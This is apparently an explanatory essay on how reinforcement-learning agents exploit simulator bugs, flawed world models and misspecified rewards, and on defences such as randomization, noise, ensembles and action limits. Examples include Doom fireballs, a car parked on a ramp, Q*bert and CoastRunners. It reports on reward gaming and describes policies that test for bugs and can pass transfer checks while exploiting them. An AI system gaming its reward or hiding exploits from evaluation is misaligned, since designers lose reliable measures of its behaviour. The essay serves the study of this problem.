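When the bug exists in half the worlds, trying the exploit without testing for the bug already scores so well that testing adds at most 50 points. Below 10%, making the bug rarer weakens the incentive to test but never removes it if testing carries no penalty. In practice, a gain of 0.9 points could easily be too small to affect training. A penalty for testing would be a stronger deterrent, for example if a failed attempt ended the episode.

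Policies for real robots already have the kind of memory this requires. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their robot hand a network with memory because the first few movements can reveal how heavy an object is or how fast a finger can move. After five seconds of simulated contact with a block, the network's memory was enough to predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. This ability helps with the intended task, but a policy could also use it to detect a bug.

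Designers could remove the memory, but the policy would perform worse. On the real robot hand, policies without memory reached a median of 3 or 3.5 targets, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. Peng and colleagues found a smaller difference on their robot arm, where the policy with memory succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 67% for a memoryless policy and 70% for a memoryless policy given a record of its last eight states and actions.

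The example also shows that successful transfer doesn't prove a policy wasn't exploiting the simulator. On a real robot without the bug, the testing policy would try the exploit once, fail, and then do the task as intended. It would earn 100 points minus the points it lost on the failed attempt, so it could pass a transfer test even though it used the exploit in simulation whenever possible.

### When randomization helps, and what can replace it

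Like Jakobi's method, domain randomization depends on designers varying the right properties. Andrychowicz and colleagues briefly tested the robot hand with a sphere, and the hand completed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they had not varied the settings that control rolling, or because small imperfections in the hand matter more for a rolling object.

Even with well-chosen ranges, uniform sampling can produce mediocre policies whose performance varies widely, as Mehta, Diaz and colleagues found in *Active Domain Randomization* (2019). Their method compares the agent's behavior in each randomized world with its behavior in a reference world, then trains more often in the worlds where the two differ most. This can make a policy more consistent, but it might also favor worlds with a bug, because an agent exploiting the bug would behave very differently there.

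*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method works without any real-world training data, provided that the real world is one of the worlds the simulator can produce and the agent can recover from its mistakes. The proof also highlights the value of memory, which lets a policy adapt to the world it is in.

These conditions are hard to meet. If every simulated world contains the same bug, none of them matches reality. The robot hand cannot recover from dropping its block, because that ends the attempt. The memory that helps a policy adapt to a real robot also lets it test for bugs.

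In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) moved walking policies for a four-legged robot called Laikago directly from simulation to the real machine without randomizing the physics, although earlier work on the same robot had done so. They concluded that this randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, and that other design decisions also affected how robust a policy was. The need for randomization may depend on the task and on how well the simulator models it, so these findings are consistent with the results from the robot hand.

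Recent work on humanoid robots still uses a lot of randomization, but training takes far less time and hardware. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on a single graphics card while varying the physics, roughening the ground and pushing the robot. OpenAI's robot hand had needed 50 hours of training on hundreds of machines, though for a different task.

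Other researchers use recordings from real robots to correct the simulator. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) compared simulated and real movements and adjusted the randomization ranges to reduce the difference. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid's policies in simulation, ran them on the real robot and recorded its movements. They then trained a second network to adjust the actions sent to the simulator so that the simulated movements matched the recordings, and continued training the policies in this corrected simulator. The robot followed its target movements more accurately than with domain randomization alone.

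Such a correction could also weaken an exploit that depends on unrealistic physics, if the recordings include the situation where the exploit occurs. A policy could still exploit a flaw in a position the real robot never reached.

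## Noise in learned simulators

A neural network can also replace the simulator. Such a network, called a world model, is trained on recordings to predict what happens after each action. A policy can then train inside it by choosing an action, receiving the predicted next observation, and responding to that prediction. Researchers call these episodes imagined. Nobody has to program the rules of the world, so the method also works where no simulator exists.

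World models are vulnerable to exploitation because their predictions are reliable mainly in situations that resemble the recordings. Training reinforces any behavior that scores well, including behavior that scores well because a prediction is wrong. Each prediction also becomes an input to the next, so a small early error can grow over a long episode.

### Fireballs that never came

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a version of the video game Doom where monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the game.

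Their system had three parts. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A very small controller with 1,088 adjustable values chose the actions. The researchers trained the first two parts on 10,000 episodes of random play, then evolved the controller entirely inside the model.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some imagined episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Real Doom has no such flaw. The world model had seen only random play, so unusual movements could take it into situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the contents of the model's memory as input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model. Ha and Schmidhuber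 compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

### Turning up the temperature

The model predicts a probability for each possible outcome, and the program draws one outcome at random. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Usually, an outcome with probability p is drawn with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values favor the most likely outcome, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more probable.

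Suppose the model gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. That chance rises to about 16% at τ = 1.3. It falls to 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game, averaging their scores over 100 episodes. The figures after ± show how much they varied.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Real score as a share of model score |
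|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 76% |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | 119% |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | 103% |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

At the two lowest temperatures, agents scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random play in the real game. The best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, where the agent did better in the real game than in the noisier model. At 1.30, both scores fell. Fireballs moved more erratically in the model, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, so it had less to learn from. Jakobi and colleagues saw a similar effect in robots evolved under doubled noise. The agent trained at 1.30 still played more consistently, with a less risky strategy.

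Few experiments measure so directly how a policy's imagined and real scores diverge as the noise changes. But Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at the lowest temperature, 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, because sampling never reached the outcomes in which fireballs form. An agent could score 2,100 there without exploiting anything, so the gap at that temperature is not all due to exploits. The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is better evidence about exploitation, because a temperature of 1.00 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and the agent still lost a quarter of its score when it moved to the real game.

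The table also shows that imagined scores are highest at the temperature with the worst real scores, so designers have to choose the temperature by testing agents in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber's second version of the study with the same table, concludes that noisier training helps prevent the controller from exploiting the model's flaws.

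That conclusion rests on one game, one type of world model and a very simple controller. The researchers did not count how often agents extinguished fireballs at each temperature or report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. Wellmer and Kwok (2021) state in a footnote to *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce the temperature results, but they give no details. Their standard world model, with no temperature adjustment, produced an agent that scored 849 in the real game, close to the 868 in the table. The instructions for the original code, *world models experiments* (2018), use a temperature of 1.25 and give an expected real score of over 900. These results make it fairly clear that agents can learn to play Doom inside a world model, but the exact shape of the temperature curve is less certain.

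### Many versions of one model

Wellmer and Kwok varied the world model itself, an approach similar to domain randomization. A learned simulator has no friction or gravity settings to change, so they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network. They trained the world model with dropout and kept it on while the controller practiced. Dropout made a new random selection at every step, so the controller practiced in a slightly different simulator each time.

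In Doom, this raised the real score from 849 to 933. The effect was larger in a car-racing game, for which the researchers tested several alternatives:

| Simulator used for practice | Real score in the racing game |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 388 |
| One model with a little random noise added to its predictions | 442 |
| One model with a lot of noise added | 180 |
| Two separately trained models, one drawn per episode | 402 |
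| Two separately trained models, one drawn per step | −77 |
| One model trained with dropout, then used without it | −36 |
| The average of ten dropout versions | −53 |
| A new dropout version at every step | 610 |

Random driving scored −53. Better predictions don't explain the last row, because the dropout model predicted a fixed set of test drives less accurately than the ordinary one. Averaging ten versions removed the benefit, since the controller then practiced in a single average world. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that the ordinary model's errors were easier to exploit, but they measured scores and did not identify particular exploits.

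How often the dropout version changed also mattered. In Doom, drawing a new version only once per episode gave a real score of 786, lower than the ordinary model's 849. Wellmer and Kwok attribute the advantage of changing it at every step to the controller encountering more than a thousand times as many versions. Rapid changes may also have prevented the controller from adapting to a version's flaws during an episode. The same approach failed with two separately trained models, probably because each stored information in its memory differently and could not use the other's.

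### Two sources of uncertainty

Temperature and model variation address different faults. Raising the temperature makes outcomes less predictable but keeps the same model, so it mainly disrupts exploits that need one particular outcome or a long run of them. It does little when the model wrongly assigns an outcome almost no probability. If the model gives a monster a one-in-a-million chance of firing when the agent stands in a certain corner, a temperature of 1.15 raises that chance only to about six in a million, so a corner that is dangerous in the game remains safe in the model.

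Varying the model can help if other versions predict fireballs in that corner. If one version in five has the flaw, standing there works only a fifth of the time. But models trained on the same recordings can share an error, especially about situations the recordings never covered, so switching between them would not help. Varying the model also does not necessarily make a predictable world less predictable, so an exploit that depends on exact timing would survive if it works in every version.

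An ensemble, or group of models, can also give a warning. When its members make different predictions about the same action, at least some of them must be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses this disagreement to estimate what the model does not know, and treats randomness in the outcomes as a separate quantity. A common way to use the estimate is to subtract it from the reward:

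r′ = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the disagreement and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty reduces what a policy gains from going where the models disagree. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried such a penalty with a simulated four-legged robot. They report that it narrowed the gap between the returns in the world model and in an ordinary simulator, by an amount that depended on λ.

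Disagreement among ensemble members is a better guide to where a model is wrong than to how wrong it is. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the ensemble from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* on recordings of one robot with one gait. Disagreement tended to be higher where errors were larger, but it understated their size even for predictions one step ahead. As predictions reached further into the future, errors grew faster than disagreement did. One cause was that the released software passed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member, which kept the members' predictions from diverging. The study trained no policies, so it does not show how much this weakens the penalty in practice.

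### Robots trained in generated video

Recent world models are much larger and often generate video. Researchers use them to improve vision-language-action models, neural networks that control a robot based on camera images and written instructions. A second network estimates from the generated video whether the robot succeeded. A policy can therefore score well by exploiting errors in the video or in the second network's estimate.

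In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signs that this still happens. They trained policies in a five-billion-parameter video model and tested them in LIBERO, an ordinary simulator of household manipulation tasks. During the first stage of training, success in the generated video could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged. In one example, the video showed a successful grasp, but the same actions failed in reality.

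Their main remedy was to update the world model as the policy changed. They trained it first on 1,500 episodes from the starting policy, then on 1,000 from the improved one, after which the imagined and actual success rates agreed better. On two groups of tasks, the policy's average success rate rose from 50.0% to 82.5%. When all 2,500 episodes came from the starting policy, the success rate still reached 77.5%, so recordings of the improved policy accounted for only about 5 of the 32.5 points gained. *WMPO* (2025) also trains its world model on the policy's own attempts, so that the model depicts failures more accurately.

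Jiang and colleagues also began some imagined episodes just before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so that errors had less time to build up. Without this step, success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives theoretical support for keeping predictions short. It derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before a weaker form of exploitation becomes possible.

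The policies also improved on physical robots. Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another, with 30 trials per task. Errors in today's models do not necessarily make practice in them useless, although they did in Doom at low temperatures.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to rate how unreliable each generated clip was, from 0 to 1, and reduced the clip's reward accordingly. Their method raised average success in LIBERO from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a simplified version of WoVR that did not update its world model. Too strong a penalty discards useful practice along with the errors, and the best strength depended on the task, as it did with temperature. A mild penalty worked best on two groups of tasks and a strong one on the third, where errors accumulated more.

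### What noise does in newer systems

Noise has several roles in these systems, and only some resemble Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting. Jiang and colleagues train their model to predict video frames from earlier frames with added noise, so that it learns to cope with imperfections in its own output. This noise does not disturb the policy. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) randomizes the length of each imagined episode, partly to stop agents from exploiting a fixed ending.

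*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the temperature experiment, and it uses noise to check individual successes. Video models start each prediction from random noise, so the same actions can produce different videos. When the judge marks an imagined attempt as successful, the method replays its actions with fresh noise. If the judge marks the second video as a failure, the attempt no longer counts toward training.

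They tested this in LIBERO with a world model that had never seen the test tasks. The starting policy succeeded 43.4% of the time. Training raised this to 49.4% without the check and 52.3% with it. After they added ten demonstrations per group of tasks to the world model's training data, the success rate was 54.5% without the check and 57.1% with it. The check helped most on long tasks, where random errors have more time to accumulate, and it made video generation take about 1.3 times as long.

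The check helped little when the world model or the judge was poor. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the world model without extra demonstrations was so inaccurate that training the policy barely changed its success rate, with or without the check. A bad judge could do more damage, as when Wang and colleagues left out the check and replaced their general-purpose judge with one trained on only ten demonstrations. Average success fell to 31.7%, well below that of the starting policy.

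A replay can only detect a false success that depends on the particular noise in the first video. If the false success recurs in 20% of replays, one replay detects it 80% of the time. If it recurs in 95% of replays, one replay detects it only 5% of the time, and training continues to reward it.

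## Coarser control, slower reactions and blurred observations

Noise makes an exploit unreliable, but restricting the agent's controls can make it impossible, because the agent may be unable to produce the movement the exploit requires. But with a coarse controller, the same command always has the same effect, so any exploit the agent can still carry out works every time.

### What each restriction rules out

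Suppose a simulated car passes through a barrier whenever its acceleration is between 0.31 and 0.34 meters per second squared. If the simulator adds a uniformly random error between -0.05 and 0.05, an agent that aims for the middle of the range succeeds 30% of the time. If the simulator instead rounds every command to the nearest multiple of 0.1, the agent can choose 0.3 or 0.4 but nothing in between, so the exploit never works. But if the range were 0.29 to 0.32, rounding would turn any command between 0.25 and 0.35 into exactly 0.3, making the exploit easier than it would be without rounding.

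An agent that acts often can recover some of the lost precision. Three steps at 0.3 and one at 0.4 average 0.325, which is enough if the exploit depends on the car's speed after four steps rather than its acceleration at one instant. To prevent this, designers have to limit how often the agent acts as well as how precise each action can be.

Frame skipping sets such a limit. In the invented game with the faulty wall, suppose the figure moves one pixel per frame, the agent decides every four frames, and the trick works only if the figure reaches the wall just as a decision comes due. The starting distance has to be a multiple of four pixels. Otherwise, waiting doesn't help, and neither does stepping back, because each step changes the distance by four pixels. But the agent could walk to the left edge of the room, where the figure stops, and start again from there. If the distance from that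 edge to the faulty wall is a multiple of four, the trick works in every episode.

Even without such a reset, random starting distances would leave the exploit available in a quarter of episodes, and an agent that can see the distance could tell which ones. If it used the exploit in those episodes for 1,000,000 points and played honestly in the rest for 20,000, the payoffs used earlier, it would average 265,000 points with no failed attempts.

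With a reaction delay of d frames, the agent chooses its action at time t from its observation at time t − d. This has no effect on a memorized list of moves, and little effect on an agent that can predict when the figure will reach the wall. Delay matters when something unexpected happens, so it is a stronger defense when combined with noise. If a sticky action spoils the approach, an agent with a ten-frame delay observes the error ten frames later, which may be too late to correct it.

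A limit on actions per minute blocks exploits that need many quick commands, but not those that need a single well-timed press. Designers can also make observations less precise by lowering image resolution or adding random error. Lower resolution discards detail permanently, whereas an agent with memory can reduce random error by averaging. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 readings of a stationary object's position cuts a typical error from four pixels to one.

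### Nine faulty rewards

The closest thing to a direct test of these restrictions comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want, and then measured the true reward. They did this in four environments:

- **Traffic.** The agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. The true reward favors short commutes and smooth driving.
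- **COVID-19.** The agent raises, lowers or maintains social-distancing rules in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. It sees daily test results but not the true number of infections. The true reward balances health, economic and political costs.
- **Riverraid.** The agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.
- **Blood glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on readings from a noisy sensor.

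The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. The largest networks were between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell abruptly.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
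| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
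| Blood glucose | Counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest exploit appeared when the traffic agent earned reward for average speed. Small networks merged the self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake. But the passengers on the ramp never got to work, and the average commute became longer.

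In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy did not measure. The glucose agent's larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost the patient more overall. A noisy sensor did not prevent this, which is unsurprising because giving extra insulin doesn't depend on one exact reading.

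### Less precise agents, better outcomes

Pan and colleagues tested control precision in the traffic environment by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen number, ε, while keeping the network size fixed. As ε shrank and control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. They varied the quality of observations by changing the share of the simulated population that received random COVID-19 tests, using the proxy that ignored political costs. More testing gave the agent better information about the epidemic, but the proxy reward again showed no clear change and the true reward fell slightly.

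The researchers show both results only as plots, without numerical values. Still, agents with coarser control or poorer information did more of what the designers wanted and lost little or none of their training score, which is what a defender would hope for.

The steady proxy reward makes these results harder to explain, however, because it should have risen if finer control had opened up a higher-scoring exploit. Instead, the agents got about the same proxy reward in a way that was worse for the true goal. When two policies score equally, training does not favor either, so the difference may come from which one is easier to find. It is also unclear whether rounding made any exploit impossible, since an agent with very coarse brakes could still stop a car on a ramp.

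Pan and colleagues count precision, along with network size and training time, as a form of "optimization power", meaning how large a range of policies the agent can effectively search. On this view, a handicap works because it makes the agent less likely to find the exploit, even if the agent could carry it out. The protection then lasts only while the agent remains weak in other ways. The experiments changed one resource at a time, so they don't show whether an agent with a large network would have learned to stop the car despite coarse control, but the nature of the exploit suggests that it could.

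Limiting one resource may also fail to prevent exploits that come from another. With the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. With the other Riverraid reward, which favored surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and generally improved the true score. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, so it survived without flying.

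The abrupt shifts make it risky to judge a handicap by testing it at one level of ability. A designer who tried several small networks in the merging task would have seen ordinary driving and had little reason to expect a slightly larger one to park on the ramp. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy, which used a small or medium-sized network. One of the researchers labeled 38 of their 74 traffic and COVID-19 policies problematic and the rest acceptable. Each detector in their main comparison had, on at least one group of policies, less than a 60% chance of ranking a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

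Handicaps can also harm honest behavior. Coarser control improved the true reward over the range Pan and colleagues tested, but the improvement must eventually stop, because a large enough ε rounds every gentle acceleration to zero. Similarly, a policymaker who cannot see an epidemic will avoid restrictions that look premature, but will also fail to impose some that are needed.

### Action limits in StarCraft II

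Game researchers have also restricted agents to find out whether they win by strategy or by speed. In December 2018, the AI laboratory DeepMind matched its program AlphaStar against two professional players of StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army in real time. AlphaStar won all ten games. It wasn't rewarded for clicking quickly, but winning by inhuman speed would have been a kind of loophole, because the game's designers assumed that players would be limited by the speed of human hands.

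DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of *AlphaStar* argued that speed did not explain the program's success. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and 678 for the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch. It took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed.

Averages can hide short bursts, though, and a battle may be decided in seconds. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a forum post about an outside analysis, put AlphaStar's rate above 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and above 1,500 for fractions of a second. DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players', and that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's average. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* described extremely precise use of Blink, which teleports a unit a short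 distance. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that action counts leave out how accurate each click was, whether it was part of a battle, and the work of moving the camera.

In those ten games, AlphaStar could see all the visible units on the map at once without moving a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to choose where to look. It was almost as strong as the original on DeepMind's internal rating, but MaNa beat a prototype of it that had trained for only seven days.

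In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a later version of AlphaStar with tighter limits. It had to view the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A delay of about 110 milliseconds separated each observation from the resulting action. The agent also decided in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

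The action limit was less strict than it sounds. In a second post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind explained that selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target counted as one action toward the limit, although the game's counter could record up to three. The agent could therefore reach 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 per minute. The limit didn't require the agent to spread these actions evenly, but it did reduce the fastest bursts, since 1,000 actions per minute would be 83 in five seconds.

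With these restrictions, AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317 and had higher peaks. TLO, who had joined the project and co-wrote the paper, judged its control excellent but not superhuman, and noticed that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. The restrictions had removed its view of the whole map at once and its fastest bursts of actions, but it still had good judgment about when to fight and some unusual precision. It could pick targets outside the camera's view more accurately than a person could, though it was less accurate within the view.

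Vinyals and colleagues also varied the action limit in smaller experiments on one map. Stricter limits made the agent considerably weaker. Looser limits also weakened it, possibly because it perfected small battlefield maneuvers instead of learning a variety of strategies. If that explanation is right, a moderate handicap can steer learning away from a shortcut and improve performance. The experiment measured playing strength, so it only indirectly supports using handicaps against exploits.

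### Worse aim and slower reactions in Quake III

DeepMind ran similar checks on agents that played capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Teams score by carrying the opponents' flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents with a beam to send them back to theirs. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training the agents on maps that changed every game, so the agents could not memorize a route.

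The agents won more often than people did and had two physical advantages. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for the human players. They also succeeded in 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for the humans. People did better at long range, probably because they had a sharper image and finer control. Tags from more than five map units away made up 17% of the human total but only 0.5% of the agents'.

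The researchers then lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often than before but still more often than people. Because the policies could not adapt, this test shows that the agents had relied partly on accurate aim.

DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* describes retraining agents so that they saw everything 267 milliseconds late throughout training, a delay comparable to the reaction times reported for human players. Strong human players won only 21% of games against them. Because these agents could have learned to depend less on quick reactions, the result is weak evidence of how the original agents would have coped with a sudden delay.

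The agents' advantage therefore did not come only from reaction speed and aim. They could also find their way around unfamiliar maps, defend their base and wait in the opponents' base for the flag to return. In a separate study, two professional game testers spent twelve hours looking for weaknesses in the same pair of unhandicapped agents, practicing against them, and still won only 25% of games.

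### Delay on a real joystick

Unlike the delay in a simulated game, which researchers choose, a physical robot's delay is unavoidable. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot at the company Keen Technologies that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick. The game keeps running while a camera records the screen, a computer chooses an action, and three motors move the stick and press the button.

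The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or roughly ten game frames, to respond to a change on the screen, not counting the time a neural network takes to choose an action. The agent picks a new action about 15 times per second, the same rate as a simulated agent that decides every four frames. Its view is blurred because the software shrinks each camera image and blends it with recent ones to reduce noise.

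The agent still learned all six games the researchers tried, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours, so delay and imprecision did not prevent it from learning behavior that needs good timing. Pong's ball moves predictably enough that an agent can start moving the paddle early.

When Javed and colleagues moved the finished policies to a second robot and joystick of the same design, performance dropped in all six games, most in those that required precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved toward the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The policies had apparently adapted to the exact delays and movements of the first robot, much as Jakobi's light-seeking robot had adapted to a noise level that never changed.

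Switching robots disrupted legitimate play here, and it would presumably disrupt a precisely timed exploit in the same way. When the researchers let the agent continue learning on the second robot in two of the games, it recovered some of its performance. An agent with a timed exploit could relearn its timing the same way.

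## Exploits that survive noise

An agent can keep using an exploit under noise if the reward from successful attempts outweighs the losses from failed ones, or if the exploit requires little precision. Two exploits found by neural networks trained on the Atari game Q\*bert seem to illustrate these cases.

### Two tricks in Q\*bert

The player in Q\*bert hops around a pyramid, changing the color of each cube and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with a simple evolutionary method. In each round, their program made 798 slightly different copies of a network and let each copy play one episode. It then averaged the 50 highest scorers, giving the best ones more weight, to produce the next network. Every episode began with up to 30 idle steps, in training and testing alike. The researchers ran the training three times and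 tested each final network in 30 episodes:

| Training run | Average score | Variation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | ± 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | ± 4,094 |

One network learned to exploit a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the cubes blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers could not explain why. The trick failed in 22 of the 30 tests, which differed only in their starting conditions.

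Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which row belongs to this network, but only the top row fits. Eight scores of about 980,000 and 22 of about 2,000 would produce its average and variation.

A trick that fails in most tests can still survive training if it scores enough when it works. With these payoffs, it beats a steady 16,673 points on average if it works just 1.5% of the time, and it worked 27% of the time. The training method also favored lucky episodes. Each copy played only one episode, so a trick that worked for one copy in 16 could fill all 50 places among the highest scorers, and there was little pressure to make it more reliable.

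The other odd strategy is a reward loophole and needs no bug. The agent collects some points at the start, then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until a purple, spring-shaped enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the cycle.

This strategy may be the one behind the middle row of the table, but that match is a guess. A repetitive cycle could explain such a steady score. Q\*bert awards points in multiples of 25, and 28 scores of 16,675 plus two of 16,650 would give exactly the reported figures. But steadiness is weak evidence, because the study lists nine other Q\*bert results, from shorter training or a rival method, and in all nine the network earned exactly the same score in all 30 tests. The researchers also trained networks with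 other settings, any of which could have produced the baiting strategy.

Those nine constant scores also show how mild the disturbance was. For many networks, up to 30 idle steps at the start did not change the score, so a steady score in this study is weak evidence of how a strategy would cope with stronger noise.

Sticky actions would be a better test, but no one seems to have published a test of either strategy with them. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports Q\*bert scores for an agent called MEME that trained and played with sticky actions. It averaged 137,998 ± 86,896 points after 200 million frames and 328,687 ± 257,053 after a billion. These scores could come from skilled play, the bug or both, and it is impossible to determine which from an average.

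The baiting strategy would probably survive sticky actions, because a jump that starts a frame late still works if the enemy is close behind. It is harder to predict whether the bug would survive, because nobody has explained what triggers it. A researcher could check for baiting by removing the purple enemy, Coily, which is an option in *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of modifiable Atari games. An agent that relied on baiting should then lose most of its points.

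Legitimate play could be fragile too. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a brick wall, the best network dug a hole through one side and sent the ball behind the wall. This is an accepted way to play well, but the network averaged 105.7 ± 158 points and quickly lost from some starting positions. Noise could have hurt this network's play as badly as it could have hurt exploitation of the Q\*bert bug.

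### Loopholes that need little precision

Random variation usually disrupts reward loopholes less than exploits that depend on precise timing, because the score rewards the wrong thing however the episode unfolds.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known exploit in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, though most people would assume that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. An agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

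The agent timed its circles to meet the targets as they reappeared, but arriving late would only delay it a little. By contrast, one badly timed jump ruins an attempt to pass through a faulty wall. Suppose racing properly earns 100 points and circling earns 120 in the same time. Noise would have to make each circle take more than 20% longer before racing earned more, and longer still if noise also lowered the racing score. OpenAI did not test the agent with added noise, so the evidence that the exploit would survive it is indirect. The agent kept its high score despite fires and collisions, which are larger disturbances than a late button press.

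Changing the course might work better. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in different places or the course had no lagoon. Varying the layout between trials could therefore remove this exploit, as long as few layouts contained a similar cluster of targets. If clusters were common, an agent that could see the course might learn to circle in layouts that had one and race in the others.

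Noise may even strengthen a loophole. In the Lego task, an arm was rewarded for raising a block's bottom face, and it flipped the block instead of stacking it. If the blocks are the same size, both moves raise that face equally high. A flipped block rests on the table, but a stacked block has to balance on another, so random errors in the arm's movements would presumably spoil more stacks than flips. For example, if noise reduced the success rate from 95% to 90% for flipping and from 90% to 60% for stacking, the loophole's advantage would grow from 5 percentage points to 30.

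Video games often reward players for killing enemies that keep appearing, which creates another durable loophole. In the Atari game Alien, Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw an agent pick up an item that made it invincible, then go to where enemies appeared and collect points for killing them. The agent's play was far from perfect because it could not tell when the invincibility ended, but the exploit did not require perfect play.

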